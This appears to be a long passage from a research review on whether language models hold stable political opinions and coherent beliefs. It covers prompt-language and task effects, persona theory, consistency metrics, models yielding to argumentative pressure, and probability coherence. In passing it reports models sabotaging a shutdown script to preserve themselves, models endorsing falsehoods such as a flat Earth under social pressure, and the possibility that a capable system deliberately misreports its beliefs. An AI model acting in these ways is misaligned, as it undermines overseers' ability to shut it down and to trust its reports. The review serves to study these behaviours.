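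Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether the differences they found between prompt languages matched the cultural values of each language's speakers, and found no match beyond chance. The language may instead act partly as a clue about who is asking. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, put hundreds of questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports that most of the models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and that the gap was much larger in Chinese models. The company then added a system prompt telling the model that it was working inside a firm in a particular country. Some models were more favourable to China when the firm was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. The idea that language acts as a clue is compatible with Waight and colleagues' account,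 since a model would need Chinese text to learn what a reader in China is likely to expect.

### The task and the conversation so far

Even in one language, the task a model is doing can change its preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. Some pairs were countries, with questions such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. The model reasoned within the task before choosing A or B. With 15 countries, six questions and 20 repeats in each order, the country comparisons took 126,000 prompts per model.

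The researchers compared every pair of tasks on every question and found a significant difference in 37% of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing only the phrasing made a significant difference in 10% of cases, and changing only the temperature did so in 5%. Compared with its own average, every model shifted towards countries in the Global South when it wrote the video script, and towards the Global North when it had no task. Earlier studies used prompts with no task and treated the result as the model's general bias, but it is closer to one end of the range of results across tasks.

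A second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, gaining money or avoiding a shutdown. The overall ranking hardly depended on the task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. Yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, and the amount of money a model treated as worth a human life typically varied by a factor of nearly two. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when given no task. Trhlik and colleagues do not try to determine whether the task changes a preference or only the model's prediction of what the reader wants to hear.

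Context can also build up while a model works. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. In half of the sessions, the manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the others, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. Hall and Nguyen also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether poor workers risked being shut down and replaced.

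The instructions did not mention politics, but after the repetitive work the models sometimes became more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. When the researchers asked for notes to future agents, some models' notes expressed the same attitude. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that its successor should "remember the feeling of having no voice". The weights did not change, so the shift must have come from the text in the context window. Hall and Nguyen do not think the models are conscious or hold the views as a person would. They suggest that the models learned from human writing how people talk about bad jobs, and wrote the same way when given one.

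### The persona account

Hall and Nguyen's explanation belongs to a family of ideas that goes back largely to "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. A base model can continue a sermon, a party manifesto or an argument between two economists, so Janus called it a simulator and the characters in its text "simulacra". On this view, the preacher and the economists have opinions about taxes, but the simulator has none of its own. It produces all of these characters, much as the laws of physics apply equally to every object.

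The current version of this account adds post-training, which makes one of the many characters learned in pretraining, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the rest. Developers reward only some of this character's traits, such as politeness and caution, but the model has learned which traits go together in human writing, so rewarding some strengthens others. If careful, educated professionals in the corpus tend to be sceptical about ghosts, an assistant that sounds like one may become sceptical too, even if no post-training example mentions ghosts.

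This would explain several of the results above. A question in Chinese, a video script and a tyrannical manager all give the model evidence about what sort of character is speaking, or to whom. It would also explain why xAI's updates moved Grok in two directions at once, if they selected a character with a mix of economic and social views that nobody had specified. Fine-tuning can also shift the persona, and so affect what the model says about subjects that the training data never mention.

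The persona account risks explaining too much, because someone can describe a character to fit any answer a model gives. Kim and colleagues' results could also be explained without a character, if the model represents its own consciousness, animal minds and God in overlapping ways, so that changing one changes the others. One way to compare the two explanations would be to ask an unaltered model to play someone who believes in animal minds and see whether its answers about God also change. The persona account predicts that they would if the two beliefs tend to occur together in the corpus. Measuring activations can also help, and the study of 275 roles described earlier suggests that personas are more than a way of describing the output.

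### Stable averages and changing answers

Many influences shape a model's politics, but its answers to standard questionnaires are surprisingly steady. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July test in which Unslop.run, a small research lab, gave 16 models the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Each model took the quiz 30 times as written and 30 times with the statements reversed. The lab also tried shuffling the questions. Fifteen of the 16 models always landed in the left-libertarian quadrant, and repeated runs spread over 0.2 to 1.2 points on a scale that goes up to ten. The tester warned that the study wasn't fully rigorous.

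Studies disagree about where chat models fall on the political spectrum. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that they tend to lean left, but showed that the Political Compass exaggerates this for some of them. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues. Compared with the positions of Sweden's parties, five of the six usually ended up near the middle. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. The middle of Swedish politics differs from the middle of an online quiz, and an essay allows a more balanced answer than a choice between "agree" and "disagree". A model could therefore be consistent in both studies but count as left-wing in one and moderate in the other.

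Models from the same country don't necessarily agree either. Ozerov found that Chinese models took a wide range of positions on China, even though China requires its companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations. Most recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused political questions, but they often endorsed official positions. In the ranking of all the models tested, the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro comes between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the French model Mistral Large 4.

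An average can stay steady while many of the individual answers change. Suppose a model answers each of the quiz's 62 questions independently, and gives the left-leaning reply with probability 0.7. Two runs would differ on about 26 questions, or 42%, on average. The total number of left-leaning replies would vary much less, with a mean of 43.4 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{62\times0.7\times0.3}$, or 3.6. Fewer than one run in a thousand would fail to produce a left-leaning majority. Amayuelas and colleagues' data show the same pattern. Their averages for each language and topic had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability for one model in one language on one topic was only 0.40.

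Averaging a model's answers removes only the variation between them. If a video script pushes every answer in the same direction, a thousand more answers will give a more precise estimate of the shifted position. The 30 runs of the Political Compass therefore show that a model's lean is repeatable on that quiz, but not that it would be the same in another language or during another task.

Averaging also works less well when the answers in a run move together. If single answers have standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ answers has standard deviation

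$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The average of 62 independent answers has a standard deviation of $0.13\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single answer. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers, it rises to $0.71\sigma$, so the questionnaire's average is not much steadier than a single answer. Grok 4.5, the exception in the Unslop.run test, gave correlated answers on economics. In about half of its runs it consistently supported free markets and agreed that taxes on the rich were too high, and in the rest it consistently took the opposite side. Its average position was slightly left of centre, which describes neither group of runs. Grok's economic answers fit two worldviews under the definition used here, and a researcher who ran the quiz once would have found only one of them.

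## Whether a model gives the same answer twice

Researchers check whether a model's answer is stable by asking again in progressively harder ways. They reword the question or change the permitted answers, sample the same prompt many times, argue with the model, or ask it to stick to a choice it has never written down. Models do well on some of these tests and badly on others, and a changed answer isn't always evidence against a belief.

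### New wording and new answer options

Early studies of models' politics usually forced them to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had given models the Political Compass quiz. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the quiz's four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When the researchers left out such instructions, two versions of GPT-4 gave no usable answers. In 95% of a sample of unusable answers from ten models, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it set out arguments for both sides. Telling models that the user would otherwise lose their job or their grandmother made some more likely to pick an option and others less likely.

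The researchers then asked two models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, about each of the 62 statements in ten slightly different ways. They set the temperature to 0, so sampling could not explain any change. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 statements and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view", though this difference in wording is no reason to change the answer. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout, so the average was again steady while individual answers changed.

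Röttger and colleagues also asked the models for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the quiz but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model showed the reverse shift on any statement. This one-sided pattern suggests that the format pushed the answers, either towards agreement in the quiz or towards disagreement in free text.

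They concluded that the models fell between a single stable persona and a mixture of many, because some opinions stayed the same under every rewording, while others varied as if drawn from a wide range. They also thought that later models might be steadier. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes switched their votes when parliamentary motions were reworded, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. Since GPT-3.5 was one of the unsteady models in 2024, stability seems to depend on the questions as well as the model. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that larger models are generally more robust, but that all of those tested on one values survey were still sensitive to paraphrasing and to the order of the options.

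In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared how much models' answers vary with question format and how much people's answers vary between countries. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Some versions reversed the order of the options, and others asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. The format of the questions could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a model's opinions resemble those of Brazilians or Germans.

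Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known result. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs, using one scale that forced a preference and another with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on the forced scale, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when it had that option.

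This fits a model that is indifferent and, when forced to choose, picks a country because of some weak association with its name. It also fits a model that learned in post-training to say that all lives are equal but still has a preference, which the forced choice reveals. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, but it does show that the ranking depended on forbidding the answer the model would otherwise have given.

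### Twenty answers to one question

Even a perfectly coherent model can vary its answers if it is indifferent between them or if the question is ambiguous. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with experiments in which models often sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Other researchers later found that most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The models had probably been resolving an unclear instruction in different ways.

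Graham and colleagues tried to write questions to which neither excuse applies. Their 175 questions are short, and each has either high stakes or a clear right answer. In one, a user who has had four beers and feels fine asks about driving home. Another asks what the model would do if it discovered how to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. The model may reason first, and its answer can take any form. A model that refuses every time, or always says that it has no preference, counts as fully consistent.

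The researchers asked each question 20 times and gave the 20 answers to an LLM judge, a language model that sorts or scores the answers of another. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put two answers in different groups if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. If a fraction $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

measured in units called nats. Suppose ten answers tell the drinker not to drive, five say that driving is fine, and five say that it is fine after a coffee. The fractions are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so $H = 0.5\ln 2 + 2\times 0.25\ln 4$, or about 1.04 nats. Raising $e$ to this power gives the number of equally common positions that would produce the same entropy, here 2.8. It is a little below three because one position is more common than the others.

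| How the 20 answers divide | Entropy (nats) | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 agree | 0 | 1 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 14 and 6 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| 10, 5 and 5 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| All 20 incompatible | 3.00 | 20 |

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats of entropy. A model would get that score if it gave the same answer all 20 times on 70% of the questions and 19 times out of 20 on the rest. The share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all 20 times ranged from 71% to 94%.

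Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and 20 samples can miss rare ones, so they don't claim that it proves the models coherent. Their idea of a clear-cut question also overlaps with what developers teach in post-training, which may favour commercial assistants. To check the judge, they gave it 87 artificial sets of answers with known groupings, and it sorted them all correctly. A much smaller judge agreed with it 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position.

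### Models that contradict themselves after narrow training

GPT-4.1 answered the same questions less consistently after fine-tuning on narrow datasets, such as insecure code or innocuous facts that together match Hitler's biography. Average entropy rose by between 0.10 and 0.85 nats across the fine-tuned versions. The insecure-code model reached 0.89 nats, equivalent to spreading its answers evenly across 2.4 positions per question. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position in all 20 answers, while the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities.

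The researchers who made the Hitler model reported that it adopted Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it often called itself something like the chancellor of Germany when asked "Who are you?", but was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" Someone who believed he was Hitler would not think the same of whoever he was talking to. The training seems to have made "Hitler" a likely answer to many questions, rather than giving the model a stable false belief about itself.

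Other contradictions concerned the models' abilities and goals. In one answer, the insecure-code model could generate malware, while in another, its developers had designed it to write romance. When it was asked about unintended goals, one answer was that it sought power by breaking the rules, and another was that it broke them to improve the world. Graham and colleagues suspect that the original model's harmless tendencies remain and mix with the new ones, producing good excuses for bad behaviour, but they did not test this by examining the activations.

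To make the models more consistent, the researchers added written reasoning to the training answers. This reduced entropy by 0.27 nats for the insecure-code model, 0.16 for the Hitler model and 0.33 for one trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, but all three remained clearly less consistent than the commercial models. A more conversational tone made no discernible difference for two models trained on politically slanted economics answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought those two back to the original model's level, but the researchers ran only a few trials and did not try this on the most incoherent models.

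Some of the incoherence might come from lost ability. On a test of school mathematics, GPT-4.1 scored 94%, the insecure-code model 78% and the score-exploiting model 74%. The insecure-code model recovered to 93% when reasoning was added to its training data, so regained ability may explain some of its gain in consistency. Lost ability can't explain all of the incoherence, since the Hitler model scored 95% and still contradicted itself.

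A smaller experiment with 20 factual questions separated the effect of framing from random variation. The researchers asked each question neutrally and in two other ways, for example with a promised tip or a threat, and took 20 answers to each version. If $G$ is the group an answer belongs to and $V$ is the version of the question, the total entropy divides into two parts:

$$H(G)=I(G;V)+H(G\mid V)$$

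$I(G;V)$ measures the spread in answers due to framing, and $H(G\mid V)$ measures the average spread within each framing. If a model answers "yes" 20 times under each of two framings and "no" 20 times under a third, its total entropy is 0.64 nats, all of it due to framing. A model that split its answers two to one under every framing would have the same total entropy, but none of it would be due to framing. Wherever the answers in the experiment varied appreciably, the spread within framings was several times larger than the spread due to framing. The commercial models took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, while the insecure-code model took a single position on none.

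### Contested policies, asked twice a day

Testing whether a model is steady on political controversies requires questions without clear answers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, ran such a test through ordinary chat apps. Twice a day for 30 days, from September to October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to rate the long-term effect of 40 actions by the last four US administrations on a scale from −5 to +5. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort.

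When given the same prompt twice in a day, the Claude models switched between rating an action good and rating it bad less than 1% of the time, Mistral 2.3% of the time and Gemini almost 4%. Two different chatbots gave opposite verdicts in only 4.3% of comparisons. Converse's respondents changed sides about 35% of the time, though over two years. The chatbots were divided on some policies, such as expanded parole and asylum admissions, for which 54% of 300 ratings were positive, 29% negative and 17% zero.

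Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day, and scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day did. One day's news could hardly explain that, so the shuffling is the more likely cause. Over the following weeks, most of the chatbots' scores drifted only slightly further.

The larger shifts came from the services. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 instead of January as the end of its training data, and its ratings changed on exactly those days. After Mistral's interface changed, its ratings were different for the rest of the month. Both versions of Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A user who got a different answer on one of those days might have thought the model's opinion was unstable, but the company had probably changed the system that was answering.

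### Are larger models less coherent?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the reassuring results for commercial models. It tested a conjecture by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of its authors, that more capable AI systems might fail erratically rather than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. He reasoned that AI systems might resemble humans, who are highly intelligent but often inconsistent and self-undermining.

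To measure this, Hägele and colleagues divided a model's error on tasks with known answers into two parts. Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

On easy questions, this share was lower for larger open Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions it was higher, though that trend was noisy. The share also rose with the length of the model's reasoning. The measure doesn't apply directly to a question such as what the voting age should be, because bias can't be defined without a correct answer.

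Graham and colleagues object that the measure can go up while a model contradicts itself less. In the multiple-choice tests, it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, because its one wrong answer is also the only one that differs from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores 0.125.

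Suppose a small model faces ten questions. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them and answers the other five correctly 80% of the time, so it departs from its usual answer in 10% of attempts. Its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model answers all ten correctly 95% of the time, so it departs from its usual answer in only 5% of attempts, but its error-incoherence is 1.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for Qwen3 and two other open families. In every family, the largest model scored lower than the smallest on four simpler measures, including entropy and the rate at which two samples disagree, so the larger models were more coherent in the ordinary sense. An earlier online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, had criticised the paper for shifting between its technical definition and the everyday one.

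Hägele and colleagues, however, measure whether a model that fails will fail in the same way next time, and they acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher score. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. For example, questions that need long reasoning tend to be harder, so the effects of length and difficulty are easy to confuse. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but errors were more scattered in the long attempts. Graham and colleagues' objection applies less to this result, because if the number of errors stays the same, the score can rise only if the answers scatter more.

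### Argument and pressure

People readily give up some beliefs, such as where a friend lives, but keep others even when they can't answer an argument against them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for claims that models maintain in the same way. They chose five on which other knowledge depends: that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, that 2 + 2 = 4 and, as a more peripheral case, that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

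The researchers use what they call an adversarial dialogue tree, in which the user asserts the opposite of one of these claims and keeps up the pressure for up to 20 turns. The user argues that the model merely repeats its training data and can't know anything, appeals to friendship and trust, uses the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticises its style of arguing. The user never offers evidence about the claim itself. The researchers counted a model as yielding if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth.

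| Round | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-4o and 4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Reasoner (V2) | All eight yielded, typically within three to eight turns; appeals to trust were enough |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro previews, DeepSeek Chat and Reasoner (V3) | All eight yielded, but some resisted appeals to trust and needed longer arguments |

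Sokol and colleagues ran each dialogue five times and counted a model as yielding if it yielded in any run. They do not report how often this happened, so their result of sixteen out of sixteen is not a failure rate. A model that yields in only one conversation in ten would have a 41% chance of yielding at least once in five independent runs.

The researchers think the models treated even arithmetic as a claim to defend with reasons, and withdrew it when they ran out of replies. They would expect a person to keep the claim even after conceding that they couldn't answer the argument, but none of the models did this. However, the researchers didn't put people through the same conversations.

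Whether yielding shows a lack of belief depends on what the model yielded to. A general argument for scepticism might lead a thoughtful person to suspend judgement about almost anything, but it counts as much against a flat Earth as a round one, so it gives no reason to endorse the falsehood. An appeal to trust is an even weaker reason to change an answer. DeepSeek Reasoner declared that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Zaller and Feldman's standard is that a change of answer should follow from a relevant consideration, and by that standard this change looks like evidence against an underlying belief. Sokol and colleagues' main results don't separate endorsement from suspended judgement, so they can't show how often models endorsed a falsehood.

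The model may also have been pretending. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they could not detect unannounced pretence. On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, what the model did next would help show whether it believed its answer. If it accepted a flat Earth and then planned a flight from Santiago to Sydney along the usual route over the far south, it would still be treating the Earth as a globe. GPT-4o then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp, which fits either a changed belief or fiction.

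On contested questions, a model should sometimes change its answer, since one that never did would be a poor reasoner. A fairer test would give the same model relevant evidence in one conversation and pressure without evidence in another, then compare how much its answer changed. Sokol and colleagues did not test political or moral claims, and they note that results may differ for those.

### A choice the model never writes down

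In the tests so far, the model has stated its position and can reread it later in the conversation. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) consider a case where it hasn't, the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that a chatbot in the first role doesn't pick an object at the start, but produces each answer to fit the previous ones, which gradually narrows the set of objects it could still name.

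A user can see this by giving up, asking for the object, and regenerating the reply. The chatbot might say "a teapot" the first time and "a kettle" the second, and both will fit every answer it has given. A person who had chosen a teapot would say "teapot" both times. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the other players secretly agree not to choose a word and each must only give an answer that leaves at least one word possible.

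Claude's planning of the rhyme "rabbit" suggests that a model can, in principle, make a hidden choice. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested whether models keep one in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026). They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one in secret, while a second model asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen. The main game continued without that exchange, so the model could not read its reply.

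| Model | Turns on which the choice changed, numbers | Same, named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

The choice changed at least once in at least 94% of games. Random sampling doesn't explain the changes, because the temperature was 0 for these models. The versions that reasoned before answering were not reliably better. GPT-4o's answers to the guesser never contradicted each other, though, so a player would have had no reason to suspect that the target was changing. The choices stayed the same only when the researchers wrote the target into the context.

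Even the low rates in the table may overstate how well the models remembered. A model biased towards one number would name it every time, as long as the answers allowed it, even if it had chosen nothing at the start. Luo and colleagues could separate memory from this bias by giving the model a list with no obvious favourite, or by shuffling the list in each copy.

Training helped only partly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it gave the ten numbers on the first turn. The rate at which the model changed its choice fell from 37% to 14%, but it still changed its choice at least once in 95% of games, and its answers contradicted each other in every game, as they had before training.

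Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an analogy for personas. They argue that a chatbot doesn't settle on one character at the start of a conversation, just as it doesn't settle on one object at the start of the game, and that the dialogue gradually rules out the alternatives. Letting the model record its choice in hidden notes, they add, is an easy remedy. A model needs no notes to keep answering that Paris is the capital of France, because pretraining has already made that by far the most likely answer, but a secretly chosen number has no such support. If a user tells a model to decide privately what the voting age should be, its later answer will be steady only if the weights or something in the context already favour one side.

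## Whether a model's answers fit together

Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60% chance of kidney disease. Someone then offers it a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. The model should accept, because the expected gain is $0.6\times2-0.4\times1=0.8$ points. A model could answer "60%" every time and still refuse the bet every time. Repeating either question would show only that its answers are stable, so researchers have to compare answers to different questions to find the inconsistency.

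### One number behind sixteen answers

One refused bet wouldn't prove much about a model's beliefs, because people also bet against their stated opinions, and putting a vague opinion into numbers introduces error. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) therefore treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. If a model has such a belief, an observer who infers it from some of the model's answers should be able to predict the others. This is roughly what interpretationists require for something to count as having a belief.

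The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the model read a patient's record and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

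The researchers asked the model 16 questions about each case, each in a separate prompt. Three were about how likely the event was, to be answered as a number, on a five-point verbal scale and as a range. The other 13 were about a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these covered four probability thresholds, each worded in three ways that should lead to the same choice. For example, the model might be told to screen anyone whose chance of disease is at least 33.3%, offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, or told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. If $p$ is the probability of winning, a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one is worth taking when $pr-(1-p)>0$, or $p>1/(r+1)$. The researchers set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

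They linked each decision to a single hidden belief $z$, between 0 and 1, with the formula

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a=1)=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a=1$ means the model screens the patient or takes the bet. The researchers estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each prompt and require $\beta$ to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when the right-hand side is zero, and a large $\beta$ makes the probability of acting change sharply around that point.

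Suppose two models are offered the bet that wins two or loses one, and both switch from declining to accepting at the correct point, $z=1/3$. The model with $\beta=4$ accepts 99% of the time when its belief is 60% and 6% of the time when its belief is 20%. The model with $\beta=0.5$ accepts 63% and 41% of the time at those same beliefs. An observer who knew each model's belief could predict the first model's bets but would often be wrong about the second's.

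The researchers estimated the formula's parameters on some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

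Predictions for the strongest models also remained accurate when the researchers estimated the parameters on two domains and tested them on the third, or left out one of the three forms of decision. Weaker models were much less predictable in these tests. Their answers had some structure, but the researchers had to estimate it again for each setting.

For the best models, the stated probability alone gave the observer over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance available from all the other answers. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less predictive. The form of the decision also affected the weaker models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical choice. The strongest models showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model that does show it may still have a degree of belief, but may not hold it as a probability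 and compare it with the threshold in the prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single instance of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five stated probabilities after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for one case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed the same reasoning also usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. A model that says 60% in one conversation and refuses the bet in another may therefore have reached a different estimate in each conversation and answered consistently with it.

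Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital formula that calculated a patient's risk from age and weight, then compared it with a threshold, would pass the same tests perfectly. The models also wrote out their reasoning before every answer, so a capable one could estimate a probability in the text and apply the rule from the prompt. Its decisions would then be coherent because it did the calculation each time, even if it kept no degree of belief between conversations.

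### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

A model's stated probability can predict its decisions well and still omit information the model uses to make them. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% risk each but diagnoses only one. If the 30% included all the information the model used, its choice would not help predict which patient is ill. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this in four medical tasks, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model stated a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

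In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability did not, though often only a little. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% or 6% for the rest. For two of the other models, the average reduction was not clearly different from zero.

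Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever clearly failed this check. Neither check requires researchers to know the model's preferences, such as how heavily it weighs a missed diagnosis. Passing both shows only that a roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made the same choices. A sufficiently capable system that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

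### The rules of probability

Probabilities must also fit each other, whatever the model does with them. Suppose a model thinks there is a 40% chance that a patient exercises. It puts the risk of disease at 10% if the patient exercises and 30% if not. Its overall risk should then be

$$0.4\times10\%+0.6\times30\%=22\%$$

A model that answers 35% when asked directly has given four numbers that cannot all be right. Yamin and colleagues ran this check on their medical tasks, and the language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check, so a model's stated risk can predict its choices well even when it is inconsistent with the other risks the model states.

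*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the consistency of a model's probability estimates depends on whether the researcher asks for them in one conversation or several. Across separate conversations, models often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. Stronger models mostly obeyed the rules within a single conversation, where they could read their earlier numbers and choose new ones to match. Similarly, a model playing twenty questions can keep its answers consistent without having settled on an object.

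Bayes' theorem governs how a probability should change with evidence. If a patient has a 30% risk, and a test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, the risk after a positive test should be

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}=63\%$$

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured the "information processing gap", which is how far a model's updates depart from Bayesian ones. They compared several ways for a model to combine evidence with what it already believes. Some gave nearly the Bayesian result, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

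The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are partly wrong. In the example above, suppose the test comes back positive for 50% of healthy people, but the model believes the figure is 20%. The correct risk is then 41%. A model that applied Bayes' theorem to its own figures would say 63%, while one that moved cautiously from 30% to 50% would be incoherent but closer to the truth. Incoherence can therefore indicate that a model has several partly wrong beliefs and habits that compensate for some of them.

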